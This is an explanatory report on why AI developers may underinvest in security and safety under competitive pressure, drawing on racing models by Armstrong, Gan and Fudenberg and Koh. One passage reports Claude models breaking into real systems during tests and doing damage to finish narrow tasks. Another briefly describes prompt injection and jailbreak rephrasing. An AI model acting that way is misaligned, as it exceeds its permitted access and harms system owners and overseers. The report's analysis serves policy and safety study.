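# Security and Safety in Competitive AI Development: Why They Lag and Whether They Pay

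## What security, safety and racing mean for an AI developer

Companies that train advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compete to release stronger models sooner, and many observers think this competition leaves too little time for security and safety. Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, said at a San Francisco conference on December 4, 2025, that AI companies don't spend more than 2% of their time thinking about security because doing so would make them slower than their competitors. Axios' *Defenders buckle down for anticipated AI attacks* (2025) reported the remark the next day and included the observation that security was much discussed when ChatGPT was new, in late 2022, but had since received little attention.

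Arora's company, Palo Alto Networks, sells security products. It had a market value of $132 billion and more than 70,000 clients at the time, according to Axios' *Palo Alto Networks CEO says AI demands a new focus* (2025), and Axios called his wider warning about AI-driven attacks partly a sales pitch. The 2% is a figure of speech. Arora did not explain whose time he was counting, such as programmers' hours or executives' attention, and Axios printed no data behind it. The company's podcast page also summarises him as believing that security always becomes an afterthought when innovation is moving fast, which does not quite fit the remark. If he is right about that, some of the neglect comes with any new technology, and a truce among AI developers would not remove it.

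Still, the remark is a useful place to start because it combines three claims that could be true or false separately: that security slows a developer down, that a slower developer loses, and that developers skimp on security as a result. It also does not specify what "security" covers.

### Four things people call security

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) define safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as resilience against deliberate attack. A self-driving car can be safe in normal conditions but open to remote hacking, and a medical system can protect its data well but give biased results.

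Writers disagree about whether misuse is a security or a safety matter. Lin and colleagues count tricking a model into writing malware as a security matter, because the person means harm. Others treat malicious use as a safety matter, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) do in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide. This broader sense of safety suits questions of cost better, because a developer has to staff the work whether the harm is accidental or intended. In this sense, safety means preventing harm from a model's own behaviour or from its misuse, and security means protecting AI systems, and the companies that build them, against theft, intrusion and manipulation.

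In arguments about AI companies the word "security" stretches over four activities, and they have rather little in common commercially.

A developer protects its own systems. The most valuable thing in them is usually the model weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. Whoever copies the weights can run the model. As ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) explains, a thief would gain many of the model's capabilities without the billions of dollars it cost to develop, and could run it without the safeguards, such as filters and refusals, that the developer applies to the commercial version. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, as it recounted in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).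 (Assessments leaked in December 2026 put both Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below the third of five levels on a scale by the research organisation RAND, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.)

A developer also tries to make its product hard to attack once customers are using it. The standard example of an attack is prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model text written to override its instructions, so that it ignores its filters or reveals information it should keep private. Bengio and colleagues report that users can sometimes get harmful output with cruder methods, such as rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, and that these attacks succeed less often than before but still at a fairly high rate.

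Making a model behave safely is a different job from securing it, because a model can do harm without an attacker. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside tester had mistakenly left the internet connection open, and the models were deliberately run without their usual cyber safeguards so that the tests would measure their full ability. In its preliminary investigation, Anthropic blamed the faulty set-up and two failings in the models. They may have explained away evidence that the systems were real because they had been told that everything was simulated, and they were willing to do damage to finish a narrow task.

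Finally, some companies sell security tools. Palo Alto Networks, for example, sells Prisma AIRS, a product for protecting AI systems. Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Takeaways On Palo Alto Networks’ $4.5B Acquisition Deal, AI Growth* that five quarters after launch, it had more than 1,000 customers and nearly $170 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions.

A company can be good at one of these and poor at another. In March 2026 Anthropic was testing a model that it described as significantly better at cybersecurity than its predecessors. The public learned of the model when *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026) revealed that the company had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone with some technical knowledge could fetch them. The publishing system had made every uploaded file public unless somebody marked it private. Within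 days a second slip exposed around 500,000 lines of source code from Claude Code, the company's programming tool, though not the model weights (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic attributed both lapses to human error and said that neither had exposed customer data. They were more embarrassing than dangerous, but they show that a company can build a model that is good at cybersecurity and still fail to secure its own files.

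Safety does depend on security in one important respect. Safeguards protect the public only while the developer controls the model, so a theft of its weights can quickly undo years of safety work. A developer that spends heavily on making its model behave well but little on its own security may be getting less safety than it thinks.

### Races and ordinary competition

Arora's remark assumes a race, meaning competition in which arriving before rivals brings a reward beyond the value of the work itself. In most business competition, a company can recover from being late. A carmaker that launches six weeks late loses six weeks of sales, but it can win customers back with a better or safer car. In a race, part of the loss is permanent because the first to arrive gains something, such as market leadership, that rivals can't win back through quality alone.

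*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents one of several formal models based on this idea. A developer's chance of winning a commercial prize depends on when it arrives relative to the others. Its odds fall if it slows down alone but stay the same if all developers slow down equally. This is why people who worry about racing tend to ask for a limit that binds every competitor at once, and put less hope in individual restraint.

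Whether AI development is a race in this sense is partly a question of fact. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. Mills also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, both preparing to sell shares to the public, are under pressure to keep producing better models to justify their valuations. But a large market is not necessarily a race, since the second company to arrive might still earn a fortune. Mills describes ordinary competition as well. Customers can leave for open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, because these can be cheaper and because some people think they are safer. The leading developers probably face both kinds of competition, in proportions that nobody has measured well.

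The distinction matters because ordinary competition can push safety up. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that supplies several deployers, businesses that build its model into their own products. In his example, the deployers are travel agencies with AI chatbots, and an agency's reputation suffers if its chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Accidents therefore raise an agency's costs, and an agency with fewer of them takes business from its rivals. Tsoy finds that this generally leads deployers to invest more in safety than would maximise total industry profits. His model covers everyday errors and explicitly excludes catastrophic ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which does cover catastrophe, agrees that competition need not reduce safety, since liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable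 systems can all change the outcome.

OpenAI's Charter makes a similar distinction, warning of late-stage development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), which quotes the Charter, says safe AI may bring some profit if customers demand it or developers fear costly regulation, but argues that racing can distort this calculation.

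Part of the distortion comes from an externality, a harm or benefit of a decision that falls on someone other than the person deciding. When a model helps somebody make fake intimate images of a real person, the victim bears most of the harm, and the price of the model does not include it. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a typical market failure. It would exist without a race, because a monopolist would also have too little reason to protect strangers, though it could protect them without fear of being overtaken.

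Researchers describe the gravest risks in terms of hazard, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. In Gan's example, a hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which makes the probability of disaster that year 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. This is slightly below 12% because each month's risk counts only if the earlier months passed safely. A developer that halves the monthly hazard but takes twice as long faces the same total risk, so going slower is not automatically safer. Delay helps if the extra months go into learning how to make the later, more dangerous models safer, which is the source of the benefit in Gan's model.

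### How money enters

Security and safety can affect a developer's finances in four ways: through spending, delay, avoided losses and extra sales.

Spending is the easiest to see, although much of it never shows up on a bill. During its push in the spring of 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. The company paid the same salaries as before but gave up those features. Computing power involves the same choice, since a chip running safety research cannot at the same time train a stronger model or serve a customer.

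Arora had in mind the delay that security causes. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that OpenAI stopped training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after one of its security incidents. At the end of November, Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen the protection of its weights and the model's alignment with human values, and began moving more than 100 additional employees to such work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. These cases fit Arora's remark that security takes time, but count against the claim that developers therefore do not bother with it. How much the delay matters depends on the kind of competition.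 Six weeks may mean only forgone income for that period or, if there really is a race, a lower chance of winning the prize.

Arora's position has shifted, or at least expanded. By September 2026 he was calling a slowdown unrealistic because "not everybody is going to pace themselves", but he also advised companies to hold back any product they do not trust to be safe (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not everybody is going to pace themselves’*). A company following that advice would find it hard to avoid sometimes being slower than a competitor.

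Security and safety can spare a developer financial losses from a stolen model, a lawsuit, or a customer who leaves after an accident. These savings are hard to budget for because when a defence works, there is no loss to measure. Often, someone other than the developer would have borne the loss. In the main version of Tsoy's model, deployers bear the full cost of an accident and the developer bears none, on the grounds that the developer does not fully control how others adapt and use its AI model.

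A developer can nonetheless earn something from preventing those accidents, through extra sales or higher fees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safer model would save a travel agency $100,000 in accidents, and that the two companies agree to split the saving evenly. The agency then pays $50,000 more for access. If the safety work costs the developer $30,000, it comes out ahead. If the work costs $70,000, the developer will not do it, although the two companies together would have been $30,000 better off. Customers pay the developer only part of what they gain, which is roughly why Tsoy finds that a developer may invest too little even when its customers value safety and pay for it.

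The bargain also depends on the agency being able to tell a safer model from a less safe one, which it often cannot do. Safety is then a hidden quality, meaning that the seller knows about it but the buyer cannot check it before buying. Arora gave an example on the same stage in December 2025. He told Axios that his staff were not using AI coding agents because they did not know what models were behind them, and that he would not expose source code that protected 82,000 companies. He had money and a strong interest in security but bought nothing, so developers with excellent defences lost the sale along with careless ones.

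Security can therefore be a cost in one sense and a source of revenue in another, even for the same company in the same year. Guarding model weights takes staff and time now, and chatbot users see no difference in the replies. A product that resists attack may bring in customers, provided they can verify that it does. Better model behaviour saves deployers money, and the developer collects some of those savings. Selling security tools brings in revenue from the first sale, but the $170 million Palo Alto Networks earns from other companies' vulnerability to attack is not evidence that Anthropic will recoup its six weeks.

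## The argument that racing reduces safety

The claim that racing makes AI developers careless rests on four premises: finishing first brings disproportionate rewards, safety and security work slows a developer down, each developer bears only part of the harm it risks, and one developer's restraint does not make its rivals stop. If all four hold, every developer may end up less careful than it would like to be, and none can fix this alone. If any premise fails badly enough, the argument fails too. For instance, a developer that loses nothing by coming second can be careful whatever its rivals do.

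### The premises and their weak points

A company that arrives first can patent or hide its inventions, make it hard for customers to switch, and buy up chips, data and researchers before they become scarce. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists these advantages, along with some of coming second. A follower can build on research that the leader paid for, watch what customers want, and wait until the regulations are clearer. Some scholars argue that followers generally do better than pioneers. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, accept that AI could turn out this way, and offer their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic case, in which being first is an advantage. That premise would be false if developers that reached a given capability some months late earned about as much as the first to reach it.

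The argument that racing reduces safety applies even if the race has no finish line. If being ahead is worth something every month, developers have a reason to hurry, especially when the gaps between them are small. Some writers do assume a finish line with an enormous prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work, gains military and economic dominance over everyone else. Because this is an assumption, the paper is not evidence that such a finish line or prize exists.

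The argument requires that the same people and chips would have produced a better model sooner if they had not been used for safety and security work. This is more specific than the claim that such work slows a developer down, which seems obvious after Anthropic's six-week postponement. Askell and colleagues explain in a footnote that safety work may well contribute to speed, as long as it contributes less than the alternatives would.

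Safety work may often contribute no less to a model's capabilities than other work, because the same work can serve both purposes. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, predicted in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) that most research would be a mixture of safety and capabilities, and that a regulator would find it very hard to tell them apart. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves safety and also makes the product noticeably better for customers. If most safety work were like that, competition would push developers to do it. The premise that safety work contributes less is more plausible for work that does nothing for the product, such as an extra month of testing or tighter limits on who can reach the model weights. Evidence that developers that cut such work improved their models no faster would refute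 it.

A developer would bear only part of the harm from a global catastrophe. The best objection to this premise is probably that its owners and staff would suffer along with everybody else, and so have as much reason as anyone to avoid it, but the harm would also fall on people outside the company. Courts can make a company pay for injuries to strangers, but, as Askell and colleagues note, they cannot collect more than the company has. It therefore has little financial reason to distinguish a disaster that would bankrupt it from one ten times worse.

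The premise would be false if a developer had to pay for all the harm it caused, or if the people running it cared about strangers' losses as much as their own. Askell and colleagues think that people at AI companies care about their effect on the world, but they treat companies as driven by profit alone to analyse the worst case. They warn that describing companies this way can help make the description true.

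Some theorists argue that fear of catastrophe gives a racing developer no reason to slow down. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a developer that holds back suffers just as much if a competitor's system causes the disaster, so the catastrophe doesn't affect its choice between going ahead and holding back. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that once a market has more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. As Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a firm that expects to suffer from a catastrophe anyway may as well take part and hope to win.

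This reasoning works only for the risk that comes from rivals. A developer could avoid the risk its own system adds, and how much that matters depends on its share of the total risk. That share may be half when there are two developers but is probably small when there are twenty, so each of the twenty can tell itself that its contribution hardly matters.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) disputes the popular version of the remaining premise, "if we don't build it, they will". Restraint can spread from one firm to others. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that convincingly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them may be better off. In some other models, rivals hold back without any commitment because they fear the disaster enough. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, also believes that good practice spreads. In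 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Those companies then became much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", but adds that the commercial race to the bottom is also very real.

An episode in September 2026 fits both views. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, without waiting for other developers. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, endorsed the call for slower progress but said that research was unlikely to slow. OpenAI thus promised to copy a practice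 that takes fairly little time. Amodei did not expect rivals to copy a slowdown in the same way, and said that limits on the rate of progress would need coordination across the industry. The premise would be false if rivals generally slowed by about as much as the developer that slowed first, and would hold in a weaker form if they slowed only a little.

### What usually makes companies careful

Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they do not generally compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that drug companies pay for more of the harm their mistakes cause. Customers who know a product is dangerous refuse to buy it or pay less for it, and they remember who made it. People injured by a product can sue. Regulators can demand evidence before a sale, fine a company afterwards or write stricter rules for the whole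 industry. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and officials for decades has a reason to be careful even if it cares only about profit.

They argue that market pressure, liability law and regulation are weaker safeguards for AI than for other products. Customers largely can't see how safe a model is, so they may have to wait to find out which models cause accidents, and one of those accidents might be irreversible. The developer may not know the risk either, because neural networks are hard to interpret and nobody can test every possible input. Some harms are too diffuse to bring to court. If people gradually lose trust in what they read online, for example, it is hard to say which company owes them damages. Regulators often lack the technical knowledge they need and may move more slowly than the technology, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can often relocate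 to another.

A race adds to these weaknesses by raising the return on speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer expects $1 million of extra testing to save it $1.2 million in lawsuits and lost customers, while $1 million spent on finishing sooner would earn it $1.1 million. It pays for the testing. Then a rival appears. Finishing sooner now also improves the developer's chance of winning the race, so $1 million spent on speed would earn it $1.5 million. The testing would still save $1.2 million, but the developer spends the money on speed.

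The rival, now more likely to lose, has a reason to cut its own testing. If both cut by the same amount, neither gains ground and both have built riskier systems. Askell and colleagues point out that this can continue until winning is barely worth it. They compare it to a price war, in which companies also do things they would all prefer to avoid. But while a price war benefits the public by lowering prices, a race to the bottom on safety hurts the public, because much of the resulting harm falls on people outside the competition.

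Their account suggests that a race does not have to end badly. If liability and regulation were strong enough to make that $1 million of testing worth $2 million to the developer, the developer would pay for it even with a rival close behind. But the paper contains no measurements of how strong these incentives are in AI, and it was written in 2019, when little regulation was aimed at AI.

### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

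*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents the argument as a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions lower its score, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

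Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain that an enmity of 0.4 means a team considers a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 1, it considers the two equally bad.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team considers reducing its safety by a small amount *d*. Its chance of winning rises by *d*/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing to a rival. On the other hand, it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *d*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

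*s* × *e*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*e* × *n*)

(If this is more than 1, the team chooses complete safety.) The number of teams matters because a team with many rivals would rarely have won anyway, so it gives up less by being careless.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases where each team knows its own capability and where all teams know each other's. The table uses their formulas with μ set to 2, so teams can differ in capability by up to twice as much as a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

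| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if no capabilities are known | If each team knows only its own | If all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, more enmity between teams always raises the risk. Adding teams also raises it, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. Adding teams then lowers the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

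Surprisingly, the risk rises when teams know one another's capabilities. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead over the second team divided by enmity. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If the two best teams learn that they are nearly level, the winner will have taken almost no precautions. AI developers can test one another's released models, and the leading American companies are often only months apart, so they seem closer to this case than to the one in which teams know nothing about capabilities.

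*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, traces the danger of public knowledge to an extreme assumption in Armstrong and colleagues' model, that even the smallest lead in score guarantees a win. In the draft's own model, chance plays a part, so a slightly better score makes a team only slightly more likely to win. Publishing capabilities leads competitors to cut corners if they discover that they are close together, and to relax if they discover that they are far apart. When small leads matter less, the second effect is stronger, and public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. Greater enmity still raises the risk. The draft also allows losers to cause a disaster, and the race then becomes more dangerous as overall safety depends more on them, because they tend to be weaker and more willing to take risks.

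The results on enmity therefore look more robust than those on information. They also suggest a remedy, examined by Bova and colleagues, in which competitors pledge in advance to give away part of any enormous profit. Sharing the prize has the same effect on safety choices as reducing enmity. If the competitors valued the donations as highly as their own profits, pledging half the prize would halve their effective enmity. In the table, that would lower the risk from 42% to 23% for two teams whose capabilities are public.

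A model like this can show that the premises lead to the conclusion and which conditions make matters worse, but not that the premises are true, because Armstrong and colleagues assume them. For instance, the score *c* − *s* assumes that precautions slow a team down. No one has measured anything corresponding to *c*, *s* or *e* at a real company.

### The price of a month's delay

Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to improve safety before a racing developer would accept it. His model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research, which trains stronger models. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the developer chooses how much of the rest goes to capability research. A larger share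 for capability research brings the developer to the end of the period sooner.

In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at each later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. He calls the reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay, net of the longer exposure to dangerous models, the "value of a month". A racing developer accepts the delay only if

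value of a month ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

The number of developers, *N*, is 3 in the baseline. The discount rate *r* is how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later, set at 0.25%, or 3% a year. The winner's prize is a share π of the industry's final value, set at one half. The parameter κ measures how much the prize depends on timing. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ. With κ at 0.075, a one-month lead multiplies the odds by about 1.08 and a one-year lead by about 2.5, so a developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize.

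To put the formula in dollars, suppose each of the three developers will be worth $1 billion if there is no catastrophe, and the winner gets another $3 billion, which matches Gan's proportions. A developer level with its rivals has a one-in-three chance of winning, so its expected value is $2 billion. If it alone arrives a month late, its chance of winning drops by about 1.67 percentage points, which costs it $50 million, or 2.5% of its expected value. Waiting a month for its money costs another 0.25%, so the delay costs 2.75% in total.

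In return, everyone is a little safer. But the developer has slowed only its own systems, which account for a third of the industry's hazard, so it gets a third of the benefit of a month's delay by everyone. To offset the 2.75% loss, a month's delay by everyone has to be worth three times as much, or 8.25%, which Gan rounds to 8.3%.

This figure has three parts. Discounting accounts for 0.25%, and would be a reason not to delay even if one company ran the whole industry. The externality adds 0.50%, because a developer ignores the losses a catastrophe would cause its rivals. The contest for the prize adds the remaining 7.5%, which is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5.

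Under a common rule, nobody's chance of winning changes, and everyone gets the full benefit of the delay. The only remaining downside is discounting, so another month is worth accepting whenever it reduces hazard by at least 0.25%. Racing developers therefore reject delays up to 33 times as valuable as the least valuable delay worth accepting under a common rule. At racing speed, one more month for everyone would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%, but a developer acting alone would be indifferent to taking the extra month.

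These are the outcomes in Gan's baseline:

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
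| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule comes close to halting capability research. Progress continues because the model assumes that each developer's computing power doubles every six months, so even a tiny share eventually amounts to a lot. Small cuts achieve little for the same reason. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% delays arrival by only about four months. The 12-month version seems easier for a government to impose, but it still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

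The prize's share of the danger depends on whether Gan removes the prize or the externality first. Removing the prize first closes about 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, as the second row shows, but removing it after the externality closes only 39%. The prize and the externality reinforce each other because a developer that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much relative weight to every gain from speed, including a better chance of the prize. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for about 65% of the gap.

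Developers could remove both by all publishing their capability findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, and each developer's research would add to a danger they all shared, so they would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. Gan admits that real publication falls short of this. Developers release their findings late and keep some private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

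Additional developers make the race worse. The required value of a month rises from 5.0% with two developers to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four, because each has more rivals to take the prize from and a smaller share of the hazard. With four, research reaches the maximum the model allows. This assumes that an extra developer doesn't change the industry's total hazard if everyone keeps the same pace. If each developer instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, each may race less hard as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who assume that developers divide a fixed pool of resources, also find that a more fragmented industry spends more on speed and less on safety.

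In this model, restraint by one developer reduces risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three developers cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the others reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it bound everyone. The fall of 18 percentage points is not trivial, but most of it comes from the developer's own restraint rather than its rivals' response. Each developer accounts for a third of the hazard, so the risk would still have fallen to about 61% if the rivals had changed nothing.

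Forcing developers to do more safety research lowers the risk, but safer conditions also make racing more attractive, which offsets part of the gain. When Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power, developers raise capability research from 50% to 75%, which is all they have left, and the risk falls to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be 4%. Gan also tests making safety research a quarter more productive. The risk would fall from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same pace, but they speed up and it falls only to 66%, which cancels about a quarter of the improvement. He therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits with no limit on speed, to lower the risk somewhat without slowing the race.

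### How much the numbers can bear

The precision of these figures is misleading. Gan calls the baseline an illustrative scenario and takes its main inputs, including the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies, from the AI Futures Project. The group offered these inputs "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe.

Gan also did not measure κ, which represents how much the prize depends on timing. He assumed that racing developers would put 50% of their computing power into capability research, calculated that a month at that pace was worth 8.3%, and chose the κ that made the two sides of the formula equal. The 7.5% for the contest is the remainder after discounting and the externality, so citing it as evidence that a commercial prize drives real developers would be circular. The exercise does show that if developers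 do race that fast despite so much danger, impatience and indifference to rivals' losses can't be the whole reason.

The prize explains less of the gap when the assumed danger is lower. When Gan starts from a 25% probability of catastrophe, the required value of a month is 1.7%, still about seven times the common-rule figure, and the prize explains less than half of the gap on average. Below about 12%, no value of κ fits, because discounting and the externality alone are enough to push developers past the assumed pace. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5% to 10%, although those are not specifically about a takeoff at full speed. A reader who accepts the researchers' figures should therefore put less weight on the prize and more on the externality.

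The argument also depends on safety knowledge accumulating while developers wait. If it did not, even a common rule would not slow anyone down. Amodei makes a similar point about timing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

The common rule maximises the developers' joint payoff and ignores everyone else's losses and gains, which affects the comparison with real companies. The externality in the formula therefore covers only losses to rivals. A rule designed to protect the public might be stricter, though it would also have to consider people who would benefit from having better AI sooner.

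Gan also leaves customer revenue out of the payoffs, so computing power that serves customers earns a developer nothing. A real company that moved chips from research to customers would earn revenue from them, so a month's delay might cost it less than the formula implies. But a real company might also hurry, because a stronger model would bring in more customers. Gan acknowledges that revenue could change the speed of the race but does not estimate in which direction. This omission is the model's most serious gap on the question of whether safety pays, because a developer in the model can never win a customer by being safer.

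## When competitors hold back

In Gan's model, restraint by one developer achieves far less than a rule that applies to all developers. But in some other models, companies that fear the same disaster can keep one another slow without a regulator.

Whether competitors hold back in a model of the race depends largely on whether the model counts catastrophe as a cost to them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race between two economies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other side does. Each economy values its own capability minus some multiple of its opponent's, so whoever pauses alone loses. The formula omits catastrophe, on the grounds that defeat by an opponent is immediate and loss of control lies in the future, so a shared danger cannot restrain either economy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also models a single choice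 by two countries, but it includes the cost of a superintelligence that escapes control, and argues that self-interest could then lead both countries to a moratorium.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. In their model, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) at every moment and can see its rival's progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises steadily but more slowly than a racing firm advances. There is no danger while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. Once the leader passes it, both firms face a hazard that depends on how far above the threshold the leader is, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

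A firm's profit rises as its own capability grows and falls by a smaller amount as its rival's capability grows. Nobody wins a final prize, so a small lead brings a small advantage.

In one example, profits grow at a rate of 2 times the firm's own speed minus 1 times its rival's speed, and the threshold rises at half of full speed. If both firms race, profits grow at a rate of 1. If both keep to the threshold, profits grow at 0.5, so slowing down together costs each firm 0.5. A firm that slows down while its rival races on loses half of its own progress and still suffers from all of its rival's, which costs it 1.0. In general, if a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, its rival's progress lowers it at rate β, and the threshold rises at speed *g*:

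cost of slowing together = (1 − *g*)(α − β)

cost of slowing alone = (1 − *g*)α

A firm weighs these costs against the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold exactly as unattractive as the changing hazard it would really face. This produces three regions:

- Below 0.5, the danger is too small to justify slowing down even together. Racing is stable and permanent pacing is not.
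- Between 0.5 and 1.0, both racing and pacing are stable, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from the pattern alone.
- Above 1.0, pacing is stable and racing is not, because a firm in the lead would slow down for a while even if its rival never did.

In the middle region, both firms would rather pace but may end up racing. At an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm gets 0.400 per unit of current profit if both pace forever and 0.345 if both race forever. But a firm with a small lead gets only 0.340 if it slows down until its rival catches up and the rival keeps racing. It should therefore slow down if it expects its rival to follow and race otherwise, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it should race either way.

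Pacing holds in this region because each firm knows that if it speeds up, the other will race too. The threat is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that races. Pacing does not require either firm to care about the public, though Fudenberg and Koh note that it would be easier to sustain if the firms counted losses to society.

Faster safety progress also favours pacing, which differs from Gan's finding that safer conditions encourage developers to speed up. In this model, the threshold is the speed at which firms can advance without risk, so the faster it rises, the less they give up by respecting it. Yet even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, racing can also be stable for some hazards that rise in proportion to the distance above the threshold.

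The hopeful result depends on where firms start. Those that start far above the threshold may keep racing even in the region where pacing is stable, because existing models remain dangerous during a pause and safety would take a long time to catch up. Restraint therefore has to begin before capabilities get too far ahead. The result also assumes that the threshold rises by itself, at no cost to either firm, and that both firms know where it is. No AI developer can measure where the threshold is, so two companies that disagreed about how dangerous their models were could each believe that they were pacing while the other was racing.

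### Hidden models and delayed discovery

A developer's strongest model is often unreleased. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also consider what happens if a firm's new capabilities become visible, and start to produce profits and danger, only after a fixed delay. A firm that stops holding back can then race unnoticed during the delay. By the time its rival responds, the firm has a lead that the rival cannot close.

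In the example, with a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.400. Breaking away is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once and about 0.417 if the rival never notices. The two strategies are equally valuable when the rival takes about 0.6 units of time to notice (these units can't be converted into months). Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails whatever the delay, and above the upper cutoff it can survive any delay, so hidden capabilities undermine pacing only between the two.

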